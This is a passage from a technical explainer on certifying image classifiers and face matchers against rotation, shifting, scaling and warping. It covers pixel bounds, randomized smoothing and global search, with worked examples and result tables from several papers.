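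With several parameters, the allowances add up. Suppose the score can change by at most 0.08 per degree of rotation, 0.04 per pixel of translation in each direction and 0.02 per percent of rescaling. On the grid of 76,219 combinations, the total allowance is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05. Subtracting it from the lowest tested score, 0.35, guarantees a score of exactly 0.30, which is not quite enough for a proof. Halving every step would raise the guarantee to 0.325 if the lowest tested score stayed at 0.35, but it would require testing 1,063,125 combinations.

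A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast the match score can change as the image is rotated, shifted or scaled. It must hold everywhere, so a finite set of tests can't establish it. The score could be 0.60 at rotations of both 4° and 4.5° and still dip to 0.20 in between.

A limit on how much a whole network can stretch the distance between two inputs is easy to prove but usually far too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can at most double that distance, multiplying their limits gives 1,024, even if no real picture reaches the limit at every layer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that finding the smallest valid limit is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks.

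### Bounding every pixel

A single pixel's value is easier to bound than a network's output. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 40 and 200, bilinear interpolation between them changes the value by at most 160 levels per pixel of movement. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) uses this limit in a system called DeepG. For each pixel, DeepG finds two straight lines, one that stays below the pixel's value over the whole range of movement and one that stays above it.

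Their example is one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns by up to 45°. DeepG samples the pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, at a few angles φ, measured in radians:

| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

It then finds the line that is as close as possible to these points without rising above any of them, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because at φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value.

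DeepG next calculates how far the line could rise above the true value anywhere in the range. It cuts the range into pieces, evaluates the excess at the middle of each piece, and adds the most the excess could grow between the middle and the edge. It keeps splitting the pieces with the highest possible excess until the remaining uncertainty is small. The result here is 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is valid at every angle in the range.

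A second program, the verifier, passes the lines through the network layer by layer. Lines give much tighter bounds than fixed ranges because they preserve the connection between pixels. Suppose a 1° turn brightens two neighbouring pixels from 0.2 to 0.6 at the same rate, and a filter subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. The verifier gets 0 if both pixels are written as 0.2 + 0.4θ, where θ is the angle in degrees, but with only the range 0.2 to 0.6 for each pixel, it gets a range of −0.4 to 0.4.

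The bounds still lose some precision in every layer. Many networks replace negative values with zero, which creates a bend that a straight line can't match. For an input between −1 and 1, the lowest valid upper line is half the input plus a half, which allows 0.5 at an input of 0, where the real output is 0. The certificate holds if the lowest possible final score of the right class exceeds the highest possible final score of every other class. Otherwise, the picture may be vulnerable or the bounds may be too loose.

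Balunović and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on both moved pictures and pixel noise. The shares in the table refer only to pictures that the network classified correctly without movement. "Intervals" is the older method, which uses fixed ranges.

| Pictures | Movement | Fooled by 100 random tries | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
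| Digits (MNIST) | Shifts ±2 pixels | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Rotation ±5°, scale ±5%, contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Rotation ±1°, scale ±1%, contrast and brightness | 3.8% | 0.0% | 54.4% |

In the last row, about 42% of the pictures are undecided, since no random try fooled the network and DeepG found no proof. DeepG has difficulty with combinations of several movements, even when each is tiny. Verification is also slow on large networks. On a network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG certified 91.1% of correctly classified pictures against rotations of ±2°, but the verifier took 528 seconds per picture.

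Training on pixel noise alone does little to protect a network against movement, but it makes resistance to movement easier to certify. For 2-pixel shifts of digit images, the certified share was 46.5% after training on random shifts, 20.2% after training on noise, and 77.0% after training on both. The gap between the two bounding lines acts like noise in the pixel values, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify when the bounds are loose.

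Later work mostly made such proofs faster or tighter. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel with several line segments instead of one. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) presents FGV, a verifier fast enough to use during training. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues introduced Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's repeated splitting with a fixed division into equal pieces that a graphics processor handles all at once.

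On DeepG's own CIFAR-10 network, which classified 74% of all pictures correctly, DeepG and Super-DeepG each certified 65% of all pictures against rotations of ±10°. DeepG took 2,390 seconds per picture on an older processor without a graphics card, and Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds. FGV certified at most 23% on this network, but on a network trained for FGV it certified 63.2% in about a second.

Cohen and colleagues also certified a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network classified 59% of unrotated pictures correctly, and they certified 18% for rotations of up to 5° in either direction. This required splitting the ten-degree range into 500 pieces and took 3.7 seconds per picture.

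Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the pixel bounds to camera movements and tested them on a runway classifier. Their method assumes a mostly flat scene, such as a road sign. This would include a printed photograph but not a face, because the nose and ears shift relative to each other when the camera moves sideways. The scene doesn't need to be flat if the camera only turns on the spot, since depth then makes no difference.

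All these guarantees are deterministic, so if the calculation is right, no movement in the range can change the answer. Most of the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a deployed network can differ slightly from the one in the proof.

### Voting over random movements

The voting defence described earlier becomes a certificate if the random movements follow a bell curve. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, call a network with such a vote a smoothed classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the movements, p the share of them that give the winning answer, and q the share that give the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every movement up to

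r = (σ / 2) (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the middle, below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

Suppose σ is 10°, and 90% of random rotations give the right answer. In the worst case, all the wrong answers come from rotations beyond 12.8° in one direction. An attacker who turns the picture by γ shifts all the random angles by γ. A 5° turn raises the share of wrong answers to at most 22%, so the vote stays right. The share could reach half only at 12.8°, which is the radius the formula gives for p = 0.9 and q = 0.1.

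The argument treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. But p, the true share of random rotations that give the right answer, can only be estimated from a sample. If 930 of 1,000 random rotations give the right answer, p is at least 90% with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with a small chance that an unlucky sample produced a false certificate. It also covers only the vote, so the operator has to run the vote on every picture, whereas a deterministic certificate covers the network itself.

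Interpolation breaks the argument, which assumes that turning a picture by 5° and then by 3° gives exactly the same result as turning it by 8°. With real pictures, each movement adds blur. In the earlier example, where a bright line moved half a pixel and back, the blur amounts to an ℓ2 error of 98 levels in every row of pixels. Fischer and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this error and make the inner classifier robust to pixel errors up to that size. They do this by adding random noise to each moved copy and taking a vote over the noisy copies too. With 100 movements and 100 noisy copies of each, one answer would take 10,000 runs of the network.

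Interpolation also weakens the guarantee a certificate gives for a picture that somebody has already altered. With pixel noise, if the answer is stable within a certain distance of the submitted picture, and the original lies within that distance, both get the same answer. With rotation, turning the submitted picture back does not restore the original, so the original is not among the pictures covered. DeepG's certificates have the same limitation. They measure a network's robustness on clean test pictures, but a passport office has only the photograph the applicant submits. One version of Fischer and colleagues' method addresses this by bounding every original that could have produced the submitted picture, but it needs more computation and gives looser limits.

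They certified rotations of ±30° for half the pictures in Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet. *TSS* (2020) matches the random change to the attack, for example using random blur to certify against blur. For rotation and rescaling, it samples many positions in the range and uses smoothing against pixel noise to cover the gaps between them. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, *TSS* takes 17.7 seconds for a digit and 1,201 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, even when the movement has only one parameter. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complex changes, using a small extra network to imitate them.

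### Global search

The GeoRobust method of Wang, Xu and colleagues searches for the worst movement without gradients or a known limit on the rate of change. It treats the range of movements as a box with one dimension per parameter and tests the movement at the centre. It then cuts the box into thirds along each dimension, tests the new centres, and selects which of the smaller boxes to cut next.

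If the score at a box's centre is ℓ, the distance to its edge is h and the limit is K, the box could contain a score as low as ℓ − Kh. Suppose one box has ℓ = 0.40 and h = 0.05, and a larger one has ℓ = 0.50 and h = 0.17. For K = 0.5, the smaller box could contain the lower score (0.375 against 0.415). For K = 2, the larger box could (0.16 against 0.30). Since K is unknown, GeoRobust divides both boxes, so it searches promising regions closely but eventually returns to every neglected one.

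After T rounds with n parameters, the lowest score found exceeds the true minimum by less than

K (T + 1)^(−1/n)

With K = 1, getting within 0.1 takes about 10 rounds for one parameter and 10,000 for four. The grouped landmark attack (GFLM) has 17 parameters, so it could take 10¹⁷ rounds.

To declare a picture safe, GeoRobust needs a lower limit on the scores for movements it has not tested. It calculates this limit from the steepest slope it has measured so far. The limit is an estimate, because a narrow dip between the tested movements could be steeper. The researchers describe the method as having provable guarantees, but they prove only that the search will eventually find the minimum if the network's rate of change has some finite limit.

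The estimate did well in their tests with one parameter, where the share of pictures certified as safe always equalled the share for which a grid search found no successful attack. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10° in either direction, as shares of all pictures. The methods were tested on different networks, so the results don't show which method is better.

| Method | Declared safe | Guarantee |
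|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | 65.0% | Deterministic |
| FGV, on a network trained for it | 63.2% | Deterministic |
| Fischer and colleagues' smoothing | 37% | Probabilistic |
| *GSmooth* | 65.6% | Probabilistic |
| *TSS* | 70.6% | Probabilistic |
| GeoRobust | 74.8% | Estimate |

GeoRobust's main advantage is speed on large networks. With all four parameters, it took 4.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a ResNet50. The researchers tested 18 networks against rotations of ±20°, rescaling of ±10% and shifts of ±22.4 pixels, a tenth of the usual picture width. One ResNet50 classified 78.4% of unmoved photographs correctly. The search found movements that reduced this to 54.0%, and only 31.1% were safe according to the estimate, which left 23% undecided. The best network, a large vision transformer called BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%, with 58.2% safe according to the estimate.

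*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (2025) turns the search over several parameters into a search along a single curve that winds through their whole range. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio used this method on networks as large as ResNet152. They acknowledge that such searches can settle on a local minimum and wrongly declare a picture safe, but they identify conditions under which theirs cannot. Outside those conditions, they found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks.

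### Warps of single pixels and features

A certificate against per-pixel warps such as stAdv has to cover a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) gives a deterministic guarantee, starting from the exact range of values that each pixel can take when no displacement exceeds a set size. For example, a pixel of value 40 next to one of 200 can reach 120 if it may draw its value from half a pixel away. If the verifier used only these ranges, it would also have to allow for torn and scrambled pictures that no smooth warp could produce. The paper therefore adds a limit on how differently neighbouring pixels may move, which lets the verifier certify smooth warps with larger displacements.

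*DeformRS* (2021) applies smoothing to the displacement field, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. It certified 90% of digits and 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 2 pixels. This radius is the ℓ2 norm of the whole field, which combines the displacements of all the pixels. Shifting an entire 28×28 digit by 2 pixels gives a field of size 2 × 28 = 56, so a radius of 2 covers a uniform shift of only 0.07 pixels. In a 112×112 face crop, it would cover moving a 30×12 block around the mouth by about 0.1 pixels. According to the paper, a certificate that covers every possible warp can cover only imperceptible ones.

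Smoothing over facial features would avoid some of this loss. The formula for r does not contain the number of parameters, so a vote over GFLM's 17 parameters would need no more samples than a vote over one angle. If all 17 changed by half a pixel, the combined change would be 0.5 × √17, or about 2.1 pixels. But applying two spline warps in sequence is not the same as applying one warp with their parameters added together, even before interpolation. The first warp moves the skin around each landmark, so the second moves different pixels than it would have in the original. The vote over noisy copies would have to tolerate this error as well as the blur.

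### From a network to a face matcher

All these results come from classifiers of digits, objects or runways, and it is unclear whether anyone has certified a face matcher against movement. The matching decision is not the main obstacle, because one proof that no allowed movement turns a photograph's embedding by more than a certain angle covers comparisons with every stored photograph. In the earlier IR152 example, a limit of 13° would rule out dodging for the same-person pair that scores 0.60, but not impersonation between two strangers who score 0, because their score is closer to the threshold.

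Getting such a limit from pixel bounds would be hard. An embedding of length 1 can turn by 13° if each of its 512 numbers changes by 0.01. Face networks are also large. The first layer of a typical ArcFace network has about 800,000 outputs, more than all the neurons in the largest network that Balunović and colleagues certified.

If the submitted photograph is moved, the proof must also cover detection and alignment. The verifier would have to show how far each detected landmark can stray from its correct place on the face, and then that the network tolerates every crop such errors can produce. According to the least-squares formulas, if every landmark can be off by up to 1 pixel of the crop in any direction, alignment can turn the crop by up to 2.2°, resize it by up to 4% or shift it by up to 1 pixel. These ranges are modest, but the verifier has to cover them in combination, and DeepG's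 certified share fell most when transformations were combined. The proof also needs an allowance for the blur from interpolating twice.

The limit on how fast the landmarks can change is the harder one to prove, because the detector's output can jump. The detector chooses the candidate region with the highest score. When two candidates have almost equal scores, a tiny movement can switch its choice and change all five landmarks at once. No finite limit on the rate of change holds at such a jump, so neither the grid argument nor GeoRobust's proof of convergence applies to the complete system.

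Smoothing does not need a limit of this kind. A matcher could make many randomly moved copies of the submitted photograph, run detection, alignment and comparison on each, and accept the pair if most copies match. With only two possible answers, q is 1 − p and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p). If σ is 2° and at least 95% of the rotated copies match, the decision holds for rotations up to 3.3°, provided the inner vote has dealt with interpolation. Each comparison would take thousands of runs of the detector and network. The vote would also be a new matcher, so the operator would have to measure the false-accept rate again.
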